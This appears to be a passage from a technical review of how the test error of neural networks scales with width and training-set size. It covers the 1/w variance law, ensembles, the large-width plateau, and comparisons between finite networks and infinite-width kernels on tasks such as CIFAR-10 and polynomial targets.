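| What follows the law | norm of the output | gap between test error and plateau |
| Variable | N − N* | width w |
| Predicted exponent | 1 | 1 (or 1/2 in N) |
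| Value to estimate first | N* | the plateau |

In random-feature regression without a penalty, the single expression 1/(w/D − 1) covers both ranges. For deep networks, Geiger and colleagues need two separate arguments, and the two laws predict very different rates. If N* is 1,000, going from 1,100 to 1,200 parameters would halve the norm but reduce a gap that shrinks as N^(−1/2) by only 4%.

The peak can raise test error well past the threshold. Geiger and colleagues also trained networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 2 to 2,048 channels per layer. The threshold was at 24 to 28 channels. Networks with 40 to 64 channels still misclassified 28% to 33% of test images on average, compared with about 22.5% for the widest. A power law fitted from 40 channels upwards would therefore include part of the descent from the peak.

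## Experiments on the approach to the large-width plateau

Well above the interpolation threshold, networks of every width fit all their training examples, but wider networks usually make fewer errors on new data. Geiger and colleagues attribute the difference to initialisation variance, which shrinks as the width w grows. They therefore derive that the gap between test error and its large-width plateau shrinks as 1/w.

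### From random weights to extra errors

The derivation assumes lazy training, in which the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines what the network learns. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that at infinite width this kernel no longer depends on the particular starting weights. At finite width it still does, and the argument has four steps:

1. The kernel varies between random starts by about w^(−1/2). It is a sum over neurons, and each neuron in a layer contributes an amount of order 1/w, which varies between starts by about as much as its own average. The w contributions add up to a total of order 1, but their random parts largely cancel and add up to only √w × 1/w = w^(−1/2).
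2. The trained output varies by about the same amount, because the kernel determines how training on one input shifts the output for others.
3. A change in the output moves the boundary between the classes, where the output is zero. This raises the misclassification rate in proportion to the square of the shift.
4. The shift is of order w^(−1/2), so the extra error is of order 1/w. In a deep network, where the parameter count N grows as w², this is N^(−1/2).

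The power in step 1 stays the same even though neurons in the same layer are not quite independent. Geiger and colleagues put the covariance between two neurons' contributions to the kernel at order 1/w³. A layer has about w² pairs of neurons, so together these covariances add about 1/w to the kernel's variance, the same order as the sum of the neurons' individual variances.

Step 2 is easiest to see with squared error and a single training example. If the output starts at zero, the trained network's prediction for a new input is the example's answer times the kernel between the new input and the example, divided by the kernel between the example and itself. If these kernel values vary by 10% at width 100, the prediction varies by a similar percentage, and at width 400 both vary by about 5%. The kernel also drifts during training, but only by about 1/w, so the derivation leaves the drift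 out at this stage. Geiger and colleagues work out the case of many examples for squared error and assume that the hinge loss used in their experiments behaves the same way.

The square in step 3 is easy to explain if the boundary is close to the best possible one. An image exactly on the best boundary is as likely to be odd as even, so the expected error is the same whichever side it falls on. The expected error added by misplacing an image grows in proportion to its distance from that boundary, and the number of misplaced images grows in proportion to the shift, so the total added error grows as the square of the shift. If the boundary is not the best one, a small shift in one direction raises the error and a shift in the other lowers it. These effects cancel on average, which again leaves a squared term. The argument requires the two classes to blend smoothly into each other, and the squared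 term is certain to raise the error only when the boundary is near the best one.

These steps compare a single network with a very large ensemble of networks of the same width. The ensemble can still differ from an infinitely wide network, as the one-example case shows. Suppose the kernel value in the denominator is 0.9 for half the starts and 1.1 for the other half. The average of 1/0.9 and 1/1.1 is about 1.01, so the average prediction is 1% too high even though the average kernel is exactly right. With 0.95 and 1.05, it is only 0.25% too high. Halving the fluctuations takes four times the width and divides the shift by four, so this bias is also of order 1/w.

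An infinitely wide network still has some randomness after training, left over from its random initial output. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calculates the mean and variance of the test loss over random initializations in this limit and finds that both follow scaling laws in the training-set size D. This randomness does not depend on width, so it is part of the plateau. Geiger and colleagues treat it as negligible for their 10,000 images.

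### A shorter argument from smoothness

Bahri and colleagues reach the same exponent more directly. They assume that a network's predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, with random deviations whose variance shrinks as 1/w. If the loss is a smooth function of the predictions, a small deviation changes it by a linear term plus a quadratic one. When the loss is averaged over random initializations, the linear term depends on the mean deviation and the quadratic term on the variance. Both are of order 1/w, so the gap between the average loss and its infinite-width value is too.

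This argument requires only that predictions concentrate around a limit and that the loss is smooth, so it doesn't depend on a decision boundary or a particular dataset. But it takes the 1/w variance from earlier work, whereas Geiger and colleagues explain where it comes from. It also doesn't directly cover the misclassification rate, because the prediction for a single image changes abruptly from right to wrong. Step 3 of the longer derivation addresses this by averaging over many images.

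The smoothness argument also doesn't require lazy training. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) derived the expansion for networks that keep learning features as they get wider. The average kernels and predictions still follow a series in powers of 1/w. In two-layer networks trained on a single example, the squared deviations from the infinite-width values fell as 1/w, as they had calculated, and stronger feature learning reduced the variance of the prediction for a new input. They describe their derivation as meeting a physics standard of rigour rather than that of a mathematical proof.

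Neither argument determines how wide a network must be before the 1/w term dominates, and that width may depend heavily on the training set. In a two-layer linear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that random initialization adds a variance term of order D/w to the training error partway through training, while the bias term stays at order 1/w. Once D is comparable to w, the leading term is no longer a good approximation. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) similarly warns that kernel eigenvalues at such widths can differ substantially from those at infinite width.

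### The odd-even task

Geiger and colleagues tested their law on the odd-even task, with 10,000 training images, five hidden layers and 20 networks of each size. Above the interpolation threshold, they described the average misclassification rate by

error = 0.054 + 6.4N^(−1/2) − 49N^(−3/4).

They took both powers from the theory and fitted the plateau and the two coefficients. The last term is a correction, which they trace to the steepness of the output. Where the output is steep, a given random change moves the zero crossing less. The measured steepness was roughly 2.1 + 51N^(−1/4), which is 7.2 for a network with 10,000 parameters and 3.7 for one with a million. Small networks therefore make fewer extra errors than the leading term implies, so the correction is negative.

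The table shows how much this matters. The terms are in percentage points, and the last column gives the exponent in N that one would infer from the gaps in that row and the next.

| Parameters N | Width w | Leading term | Correction | Gap | Apparent exponent in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 48 | 6.40 | −4.90 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 156 | 2.02 | −0.87 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 498 | 0.64 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
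| 10,000,000 | 1,579 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.17 | |

The formula's true exponent is 1/2, but an experimenter who knew the plateau exactly would still measure a smaller one in every row. In terms of width, the apparent exponents are about 0.23, 0.75 and 0.89 instead of 1. The 0.23 means little, because the formula peaks near 17,000 parameters and so both rises and falls within the range from 10,000 to 100,000. The other two are more troubling because they look like the exponents of ordinary power laws. Even at 6.4 million parameters, the size of one network that Geiger and colleagues examined, the correction cancels 15% of the leading term. That share would fall to 1% only at about 340 billion parameters.

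An error in the fitted plateau similarly distorts the exponent. If the plateau were 5.3% instead of 5.4%, a difference of 50 of the 50,000 test images, the exponent between one and ten million parameters would drop from 0.44 to 0.33. At 5.5%, it would rise to 0.71.

Geiger and colleagues also measured the difference between the error of single networks and that of an ensemble of 20. Both errors can be measured at each size, so this avoids fitting a plateau. With both exponents again taken from the theory, the fit was 7.6N^(−1/2) − 59N^(−3/4). When they instead fitted a single power law with a free exponent, they got −0.42. This is close to the two-term formula's average log-log slope of −0.41 between 100,000 and ten million parameters. The free fit therefore does not contradict an exponent of 1/2, though no one would have inferred that value from it without the theory.

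The free fits for the intermediate steps gave similar results. The part of the steepness that depends on size fell with an exponent of −0.28 instead of the expected −1/4. Test error rose as the 2.5th power of the boundary shift instead of the square, and the shift grew as the 1.1th power of its theoretical estimate instead of in direct proportion. Geiger and colleagues call the fits for the steepness and for the squared shift rather sloppy, because each also involved estimating a limiting value.

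The size of the correction terms also casts some doubt on the expansion. In the fit to the steepness, the correction, which should vanish as N grows, is larger than the constant term until N reaches about 350,000, and it is still nearly half as large as the constant term at 6.4 million. Terms that the formula omits, such as those of order 1/N, are therefore probably not negligible. The coefficients 6.4 and −49 are better read as a summary of the curve over the measured sizes than as its behaviour at infinite width. Convergence may be slow because every width in the table is well below 10,000, the number of training images, even though most of the parameter counts are above it.

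### Averaging networks instead of widening them

Widening a network changes its capacity, training dynamics and amount of feature learning all at once, and any of these could lower the error, so a good curve fit does not establish the cause. Averaging several networks of the same width changes only the initialisation variance. If that variance causes the gap in error between narrow and wide networks, an ensemble of narrow networks should do about as well as one very wide network, and the ensemble's error should barely depend on width.

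On the odd-even task, the error of 20 averaged networks was nearly flat above the threshold, while the error of single networks kept falling. Averaging 20 networks leaves one-twentieth of the variance, so only a very slight slope should remain. Geiger and colleagues also varied the number of networks averaged at a fixed width of 60, on a version of the task with 30 numbers per image. They estimated the error of an infinitely large ensemble at 2.15%. The excess over this error fell as the inverse of the number of networks, and the boundary shift fell as the inverse square root of that number. The excess error rose as the square of the shift. These results support step 3 of the derivation without relying on a change in width. Close to the threshold, the variance is too large for averaging to help much.

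The ensemble curve was not quite flat, and its lowest point was just above the threshold. By the fitted formulas, single networks with 100,000 parameters are 1.15 points above the plateau and 1.35 points above the ensemble, so the ensemble is about 0.2 points below the plateau. Finite-width bias can evidently be negative, meaning that an ensemble of finite networks can have lower error than an infinitely wide network. Part of the difference may come from the random initial output, which averaging removes at any width.

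Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation for the dip. Under the usual scaling of the output, widening the network also moves it from feature learning to lazy training, where test error can plateau at a different level. To separate the two effects, they multiplied the output by a factor that shrinks with width w as 1/√w, which keeps the amount of feature learning steady. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, divided into two classes, with 20 random starts for each setting.

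In both lazy and rich training, at a fixed amount of feature learning, the ensemble's error was essentially independent of width and the variance of the output fell as 1/w. The variance law therefore does not require lazy training, although its original derivation assumes it. Seeing this scaling clearly required cutting the training set from 10,000 images to 1,000, because the larger set would have needed wider networks. This fits the suspicion that width has to be large relative to D.

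Whether lazy training or feature learning had the lower plateau depended on the task. Fully connected networks usually did better with lazy training, but feature learning was slightly better on the ten-number version of MNIST. The ensemble curve dipped at finite width on that same task, which fits the explanation. Going from three to nine hidden layers hardly changed the ensemble's error but made single networks worse, presumably because random initialization matters more in deeper networks.

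### Ensembles on CIFAR-10

The dip was much larger for the convolutional networks that Geiger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of 20 networks with 64 channels per layer reached an accuracy of about 80.7%, while single networks of about that width reached at most 72%. The best single networks were the widest, with 1,280 channels, and averaged about 77.5%. The number of weights between convolutional layers grows as the square of the number of channels, so the whole ensemble has about one-twentieth as many of these weights as one of the widest networks.

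This is strong evidence that random initialisation causes much of the error of the narrower networks. In the simplest version of the theory, width only reduces initialisation variance, so the ensemble should match a very wide network, but it did three points better. Either the single wide networks still had considerable variance, or the narrower ones learned better features. Geiger and colleagues found the best ensemble at 64 channels rather than at a larger width, which suggests that better features are at least part of the explanation. In the later study, convolutional networks also did better on CIFAR-10 with feature learning than with lazy training.

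Bordelon and Pehlevan found a bias in the opposite direction. They trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, eight for each width, while holding the amount of feature learning fixed. Wider networks had lower error even after averaging over the eight networks, mainly because narrow networks learned more slowly. The fitted learning rate of the ensemble approached its limit as 1/w at large widths, but not below about 100 channels. On a smaller subset of CIFAR-10, the 1/w correction described the learning rate well. Once they rescaled time to account for the different speeds, the training losses of the ensembles coincided.

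The two results are compatible. A difference in speed matters when networks train for equal times, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's comparison, but much less when each trains until it fits its data. Ensembling therefore isolates the effect of initialisation variance only if the experimenter also controls feature learning and training time. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* argues that ensembling is not equivalent to widening when training uses each example once.

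### Does averaging recover the infinite network?

Theorists disagree about how closely a large ensemble should match an infinitely wide network. Atanasov et al. argue that the leading fluctuations of the kernel have mean zero, so they cancel in the average, and the ensemble's error differs from the infinite-width error only by terms smaller than 1/w. Vyas et al. and Geiger et al. expect the average prediction to shift by order 1/w, which can change the error by the same order. The one-example calculation supports the larger estimate in general, because fluctuations with mean zero in a denominator still shift the average. A first-order argument leaves out this shift.

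The shift does vanish in random-feature models above the threshold with no penalty, where d'Ascoli and colleagues found that a very large ensemble has the same error as an infinitely wide model. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that the individual predictions are also the same. The kernel values in the numerator and denominator fluctuate together so that their effects on the average cancel. With a small ridge penalty, the match is only approximate. For trained networks, whether the ensemble curve is flat depends on how large the bias is.

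The difference between the two kinds of model also affects a practical recommendation. Geiger and colleagues advise anyone with a fixed computing budget to average several networks somewhat above the threshold instead of training one very wide network. The reason is that K deep networks of width w have about as many weights as one network of width √K × w, but averaging them divides the variance by K, while the wider network divides it by only √K. By the fitted formulas, averaging 20 odd-even networks of 100,000 parameters each would leave about 0.07 points of variance, while one network with the same two million parameters would be 0.36 points above its plateau.

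Random-feature models have no such advantage, because their parameter count grows in proportion to width. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that dividing a fixed number of features among several models never lowers the best achievable error if the ridge penalty is tuned. Dern and colleagues find that, without a penalty, ensembles quickly approach the error of a single model with the same total number of features. The argument for ensembles of deep networks therefore depends on the exponent of 1/2 in N, and it is weaker if widening also improves the features or speeds up learning.

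### Networks far wider than their training sets

Bahri and colleagues measured the exponent in a setting where the 1/w term should dominate. They used only 100 training examples and networks with two fully connected hidden layers, whose widths ranged from 64 to 11,585. They trained the networks for 100 to 500 steps, using every example in each step, a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights. They used cross-entropy loss for most of the networks and squared error for some.

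Bahri and colleagues estimated the plateau using linearised networks instead of fitting it. For each network, they also trained a linearised copy, which starts from the same weights but replaces the network's output with its linear approximation around those weights. The copy's kernel cannot change during training. At infinite width, a network trained with small steps and its linearised copy learn the same function, so they used the copy's test loss as an estimate of the infinite-width loss. They subtracted it from the network's own loss and averaged the difference over 50 random starts at each width.

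The remaining gap fell as an inverse power of width, with an exponent close to 1. This held across the datasets, for both losses, and for both rectified linear and S-shaped neurons. The widest network was 181 times as wide as the narrowest, a long range for a power law, and subtracting a copy with the same initialization removes much of the scatter. The exponent is more convincing here than in the odd-even experiment because it did not depend on a fitted plateau or a large correction term. But the width results cover only fully connected networks, since the paper used its convolutional networks in sweeps over the amount of data.

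Subtracting the linearised copy's loss removes the plateau and most of the error caused by the random kernel, because the copy has the same width as the original network and starts training with the same kernel. The remainder comes mainly from the kernel's drift during training, which is of order 1/w. The sweeps support the general claim that finite-width effects shrink as 1/w, but they do not directly test the mechanism that Geiger and colleagues propose. The gap between single networks and ensembles tests that mechanism, although its exponent is less certain.

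### Fitted and computed plateaus

The two designs have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Geiger and colleagues, odd-even task | Bahri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | 100 |
| Width relative to examples | mostly far smaller | mostly far larger |
| End of training | when the network fits its data | after 100 to 500 steps |
| Test error | misclassification rate | cross-entropy or squared error |
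| Plateau | fitted to the curve | estimated from a linearised copy |
| Random starts per size | 20 | 50 |
| Exponent in width | 1 assumed; 0.84 if free (ensemble gap) | close to 1 |

A training set of 100 examples is one five-hundredth the size of CIFAR-10's. If the ratio of width to training-set size is what matters, as in random-feature models, a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 would need a width of about 5.8 million to match the widest one in the sweeps, and nobody trains networks that wide. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train real networks. Their experiment is good evidence that the limiting law exists for small, briefly trained networks, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary network ever gets close to it.

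A third design avoids both the fitted plateau and the tiny dataset. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) uses the error of the exact infinite-width kernel on the full CIFAR-10 training set as the plateau. Computing one type of convolutional kernel took about 1,200 hours of GPU time. The paper compares these kernels with finite networks trained on squared error. This comparison can test whether networks approach the plateau that the theory predicts, but the paper does not fit an exponent.

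For fully connected networks, the infinite-width kernel beat single networks with a width of 2,048, and averaging several networks closed the gap. The single networks therefore did worse mostly because of variance from their random initialisation, as Geiger and colleagues would expect. The training set was much larger than theirs.

By contrast, convolutional networks that average their features over all positions in the image did better at finite width than the corresponding kernel, even without an ensemble, and ensembling increased their lead. Fitting their error with a curve that falls to a plateau at the kernel's error would make no sense, because their error is already lower. Lee and colleagues found that convolutional networks that keep the positions separate were most accurate at an intermediate width under the scaling from NTK theory, but improved steadily with width under the standard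 scaling. The interpolation peak cannot explain why an intermediate width was best under NTK scaling, because all the widths were large enough to fit the training data.

The training method can also move the plateau. Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, stop even wide networks from matching the kernel. Bahri and colleagues avoided both, which made their subtraction valid but restricted their result to an unusual way of training.

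Training time may matter most. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* distinguishes an early phase of training, in which finite width changes the loss by about 1/w in both lazy and rich networks, from a late phase, in which the exponent depends on the task. Its late-phase examples come from CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, and from Wikipedia text. Vyas and colleagues also note that higher-order effects of finite width can accumulate late in training. A few hundred steps on 100 images may be too few for such effects to appear, so an exponent of 1 in those sweeps does not rule out a smaller one in networks trained for much longer.

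## Experiments that vary width and training-set size together

Most experiments on the large-width plateau used a single training-set size, so they could not show how much wider a network must be as its training set grows. The required width depends on how fast test error falls with training-set size D when width does not limit it, and on the value of D at which a given width w starts to limit test error.

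### Small networks with plenty of data

Bahri and colleagues measured the effect of data alone in two opposite settings. In one, they used a fully connected network so small that data were never scarce. Its layers were eight neurons wide, and it had roughly 1,000 trained weights. To keep it that small, they first pooled the pixels of each image. Pooling a 32 × 32 colour photograph in 4 × 4 blocks reduces the number of inputs from 3,072 to 192, and the number of weights needed to connect them to eight neurons from 24,576 to 1,536.

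Such a network would still make many errors with unlimited data, so its test error levels off at a plateau as D grows, just as it does when w grows. The gap between the test error and this plateau shrank as an inverse power of D, with exponents close to 1. This held for several image datasets, for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for cross-entropy and squared error. Each measurement was an average over 20 random training sets. As far as Bahri and colleagues knew, nobody had shown this before for deep networks on realistic data.

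The explanation is much the same as for the 1/w law. A gradient computed from D examples differs from the gradient for unlimited data by a random error of order 1/√D. These errors average to zero over many training sets, so they change the mean test error only through their squares, which are of order 1/D. Bahri and colleagues do not prove this for training on small random batches, and these experiments used every example in each training step.

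### Wide networks that are short of data

For the other setting, Bahri and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image network with extra channels, on subsets of standard image datasets. It had 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels, enough that the size of the training set limited its performance. They trained every network for 78,125 steps, equivalent to 200 passes through the full dataset, so a network trained on a tenth of the images processed each one about 2,000 times. The test loss fell as a power of D, with an exponent that differed between datasets. The misclassification rate behaved similarly.

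Bahri and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause of the differences. In the first, they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories. The error depended on the number of categories, but the exponent did not visibly change. In the second, they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, and the exponent changed markedly with the strength of the noise. They suggest that the network mostly learns the structure of the images, whatever the labels. This fits the resolution-limited picture, in which the exponent depends on the number of directions in which the data vary.

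The evidence that labels don't matter is rather weak, though. The merged categories grouped classes with related meanings, so a network that can separate the 100 original classes can also separate the groups. Arbitrary groupings would have been a harder test. In the same paper, replacing real labels with synthetic ones changed the exponent of models with fixed features.

The exponent in D also depended on the width. When Bahri and colleagues varied the number of channels from one to 12 times the basic number on CIFAR-10, the exponent rose with width and then levelled off. Varying the depth from 10 to 40 layers affected it less. One likely reason for the effect of width is that a narrow network approaches its own plateau as data accumulate, which flattens its curve. Nguyen and Barbier's wider students also had steeper curves, but that was because they overfitted small training sets.

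### Learning curves up to five million images

Before these measurements, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) had reported power laws for the error of trained networks. According to Bahri and colleagues, the exponents in this literature are typically between 0 and 1. There is still no agreed explanation for their values.

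Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, removed width as a variable by using the fixed kernels of infinitely wide lazy networks. They calculated these kernels for three architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network without pooling, and Myrtle, a deeper convolutional network that averages over positions in the image. The training images came from CIFAR-5M, a dataset produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The kernel for five million of these images took up about 100 terabytes.

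Beyond the smallest training sets, the squared error fell as a power of D over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was larger for the more complex architectures and for test images that were more like the training images. It was highest for new CIFAR-5M images, lower for CIFAR-10, and lowest for CIFAR-10.1, a later replacement test set. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, the exponent rose with image resolution.

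A power law in D therefore does not require feature learning, since these kernels never change. The exponent depends on the kernel as well as the images, because the three kernels gave different exponents for the same images.

### The point at which width becomes the constraint

To find where finite width starts to matter, Atanasov and colleagues chose a task simple enough that they could calculate the infinite-width error exactly. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a noiseless polynomial, of degree 1 to 4, in the input's position along one direction. The main experiments used networks of depth 3, which have three layers of weights and two hidden layers of rectified linear neurons. They trained each network on squared error until it fitted the data almost exactly.

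The experiments varied the width from 30 to 2,150 (up to 1,000 in the main results), the training set from 30 to 10,000 examples, and the output multiplier across five values from 0.1 (rich training) to 20 (lazy training). With four polynomials, this gives 1,800 settings. At 400 networks per setting, the design requires 720,000 networks.

Width limited test error even in networks that would usually seem big enough. A network of width 1,000 has about a million weights, roughly 100 times the size of the largest training set, and is far from the interpolation threshold. With few examples, the lazy networks did about as well as the infinitely wide one. As D grew, the infinite-width error kept falling while the error of single networks levelled off. Rich networks did better than the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of D, but they also did worse than it at larger D.

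Averaging 20 networks removed most of this shortfall in the lazy case, so initialisation variance was the cause. The share of the test error that came from initialisation rose steadily as the training set grew. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset, here called D*, as the training-set size at which this share reaches one half, so a very large ensemble would have half the error of a single network. The measured D* grew roughly as √w.

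### Why the onset grows as the square root of width

The square root comes from two rates. On this task, the error of the infinitely wide network falls as D^(−2). The initialisation variance falls as 1/w and, in the explanation that Atanasov and colleagues give, stays about the same as D grows. Together,

error ≈ A/D² + B/w,

where A and B are constants. The two terms are equal at

D* = √(Aw/B).

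Four times the width therefore doubles D*. The table uses invented constants, A = 100 and B = 1.

| Width w | Onset D* | Error with 50 examples | Error with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0500 | 0.0101 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.0425 | 0.0026 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.0406 | 0.0007 |
| no limit | none | 0.0400 | 0.0001 |

With 50 training examples, making the network 16 times as wide reduces the error by only 19%, but with 1,000 examples, the same increase in width reduces it by a factor of about 14. To keep width from limiting the error, it has to grow as the square of the training-set size, D. Ten times the data requires 100 times the width, or about 10,000 times the parameters in a deep network.

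This rule is specific to the task. The infinite-width error falls as fast as D^(−2) because the target is a single pattern of the kernel, which makes it very easy to learn. The random-feature results of Defilippis and colleagues give the same two rates for an easy target when the spectrum exponent a is close to zero. On realistic tasks the error usually falls more slowly. If it falls as D^(−β), Atanasov and colleagues expect D* to grow as w^(1/β). With β = 1/2, quadrupling the width would raise D* 16-fold, so a moderately wide network would be wide enough for much more data.

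They did not test this more general rule, and there is some reason to doubt it, because it assumes that the initialisation variance does not grow with D. In a random-feature model with a random target, the plateau falls as D^(−a) but the gap to it changes as D^(1−a)/w. The ratio of the gap to the plateau is D/w, so the onset is proportional to the width for any a. It is not known which rule applies to photographs, and the answer substantially affects how wide a network needs to be.

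### Delaying the onset

Rich training moved the onset to larger training sets and lowered the error beyond it. Atanasov and colleagues attribute this to the neural tangent kernel (NTK). They measured how much of the kernel's total strength lay along the target and found that this alignment rose with richer training and more data. With a better-aligned kernel, a network needs less data to learn the target. Earlier work on small initialisations suggests that the kernel evolves in nearly the same way from every random initialisation, which would reduce the variance between networks.

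Atanasov and colleagues reproduced part of this behaviour in a simplified model that adds random noise to a fixed set of features. If the noise variance is of order 1/w, the onset again grows roughly as √w. Strengthening the target's pattern in the kernel lowers the error both before and after the onset, as rich training does. But the model does not explain why rich training helps so little when data are scarce. It matched the experiments better when the strengthening grew as √D, a growth rate they took from another study rather than derived.

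The advantage of rich training also depended on the task and the architecture. Deeper networks and networks with more inputs outperformed the infinite-width kernel over a larger range of D. The number of inputs matters because the target depends on only one direction, so a network gains more from learning to ignore the other directions when there are more of them. The benefit might be much smaller for a target that depended equally on all the inputs.

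Ensembles delay the onset by reducing the variance directly. Ensembling helped lazy networks over most of the range and rich networks mainly at large D. Atanasov and colleagues compared the usual ensemble, which averages the networks' outputs, with one that averages their trained kernels and then does a single regression. On a linear target with networks of width 100, averaging the kernels worked better, especially for lazy networks. This is expected if fluctuations in the kernel also shift the average output, because averaging the kernels first removes most of those fluctuations.

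### The check on photographs

Atanasov and colleagues repeated part of the study with Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks to distinguish four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, using between 512 and 32,768 images. For each training-set size, they used five training sets and an ensemble of 20 networks.

Lazy networks had higher squared error than rich ones at every training-set size. They also gained more from ensembling once D was large, and the laziest became variance-limited earliest. Ensembles of rich networks performed best. The results for photographs matched those for polynomials in these respects, but with photographs the variance of the rich networks eventually began to fall as data were added, which contradicts the assumption of constant variance on this task.

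This check supports the claims about rich training and ensembles, but it cannot test whether D* grows as √w or as any other power of the width, because all the networks had width 64.

### Kernels before and after training

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether changes in the kernel during training account for a network's performance. They ran kernel regression on the same training data with each network's final kernel, which reproduced the network's learning curve at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, for both lazy and rich training. Regression with the initial kernel matched the lazy networks, but its predictions differed noticeably from those of the rich networks.

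Any advantage a rich network has over a random-feature model on this task must come from how training changes the kernel, and the last step is still ordinary regression. The trained kernel does not by itself explain the network's success, however, because one has to train the network to obtain it.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how networks and kernels improve with more training data. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M images. They trained a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer and compared it with the kernel of the same network before training and with the infinite-width kernel. All three used the same scaling and optimiser, so they would give identical results at infinite width. The table gives the fitted exponents of the misclassification rate and how much more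 data each implies is needed to halve the error.

| Method | Exponent in D | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's kernel before training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

Two earlier studies found that networks scale better than their initial kernels. They did not settle whether using infinite-width kernels would close this gap, since a finite network's initial kernel also contains random noise. Vyas and colleagues show that on this task, infinite width closes only a small part of the gap.

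The network's advantage persisted under most changes to the experiment. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and using a tenth of the original rate gave 0.262. The table's figures use early stopping at the best point. Without early stopping, the network's exponent was 0.292 and the infinite-width kernel's was 0.219. Vyas and colleagues also ran a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, but they do not claim that the result holds for every dataset and architecture.

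On the photographs, the network's lead over the infinite-width kernel grew as data were added, whereas on the polynomial task every network eventually fell behind the kernel. This is probably because the kernel learns at different rates on the two tasks. Its squared error fell as D^(−2) on the polynomials, while its misclassification rate fell only as about D^(−0.2) on the photographs. When the kernel improves that slowly, a finite network's initialisation variance can remain a small part of the total error up to much larger training sets.

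### Do features learned from one training set keep scaling?

Vyas and colleagues also fitted data with kernels taken from trained networks. When the network and the kernel regression used the same number of examples, their errors were similar, as on the polynomial task. They also used each kernel to fit only 500 examples, and found that the kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more images, up to about a million. Since the regression always used 500 examples, the improvement came from better features.

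A kernel taken from one network and held fixed did not scale as well. The exponent was 0.103 for the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images and 0.097 for that of one trained on 64,000. Both are lower than the exponent of the untrained kernel, although the second kernel had lower error than the first. A kernel with good features can have a low exponent because, if it already performs well with few examples, it has less to gain from more. But no fixed kernel in these experiments reproduced the network's exponent, so the network's scaling seems to depend on its features improving with D.

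The features also kept changing throughout training. With 64,000 images, the network and its initial kernel had similar test errors for only about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the data, after which the network had lower error. The test error of kernels taken at successive times during training kept falling along a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. Earlier studies had instead concluded from plots with linear axes that the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles.

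In their supplement, Bahri and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 labels using features from the last hidden layer of a trained Wide ResNet. The loss fell faster with training-set size than it did for the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks. Ordinary trained networks also had much larger scaling exponents than models that fitted real labels using fixed random features.

Bahri and colleagues' comparison differs from the other in that it used squared error instead of the misclassification rate, ten classes instead of two, and only the last layer's features instead of the full kernel. They had also trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 beforehand, so D is the number of examples used in the final fit and does not include those used to train the features. The result shows that trained features can be much better than random ones on the same task. It is less informative about how fast a network improves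 when it learns both its features and its output weights from the same D examples.

### Networks and kernels on the same 45,000 images

An exponent describes how fast a method improves but not how well it does at a given size. Lee and colleagues compared finite and infinite networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Besides the NTK, they included the kernel of an infinitely wide random-feature model, a network in which only the output weights learn. The table gives misclassification rates in percent, without data augmentation. The finite fully connected networks had 2,048 neurons per layer, and the finite convolutional ones had 512 channels.

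| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, basic training | 54 | 39 | 19 |
| One network, tuned training | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Average of 64 networks, basic training | 42 | 29 | 15 |
| Infinite width, lazy training | 42 | 33 | 23 |
| Infinite width, random features | 41 | 33 | 22 |

Basic training uses a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights. Tuned training allows a larger learning rate, weight decay and early stopping. The kernels had a tuned ridge penalty, so the basic networks were at some disadvantage.

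The last two rows are nearly the same. At infinite width, lazily training the hidden layers gave no improvement over leaving them random, even though every weight is trainable in the NTK. Training the hidden layers helped only in finite networks, and the benefit depended on the architecture. Without pooling, it also depended on tuning, since single convolutional networks did worse than the random-feature model after basic training but ten points better after tuning.

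Lee and colleagues suggest why tuning matters so much in convolutional networks without pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so when an image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. An infinitely wide network without pooling cannot benefit from this property, and wide networks with basic training seemed not to benefit either. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, these wide networks lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network did. A narrower network trained with weight decay lost much less accuracy.

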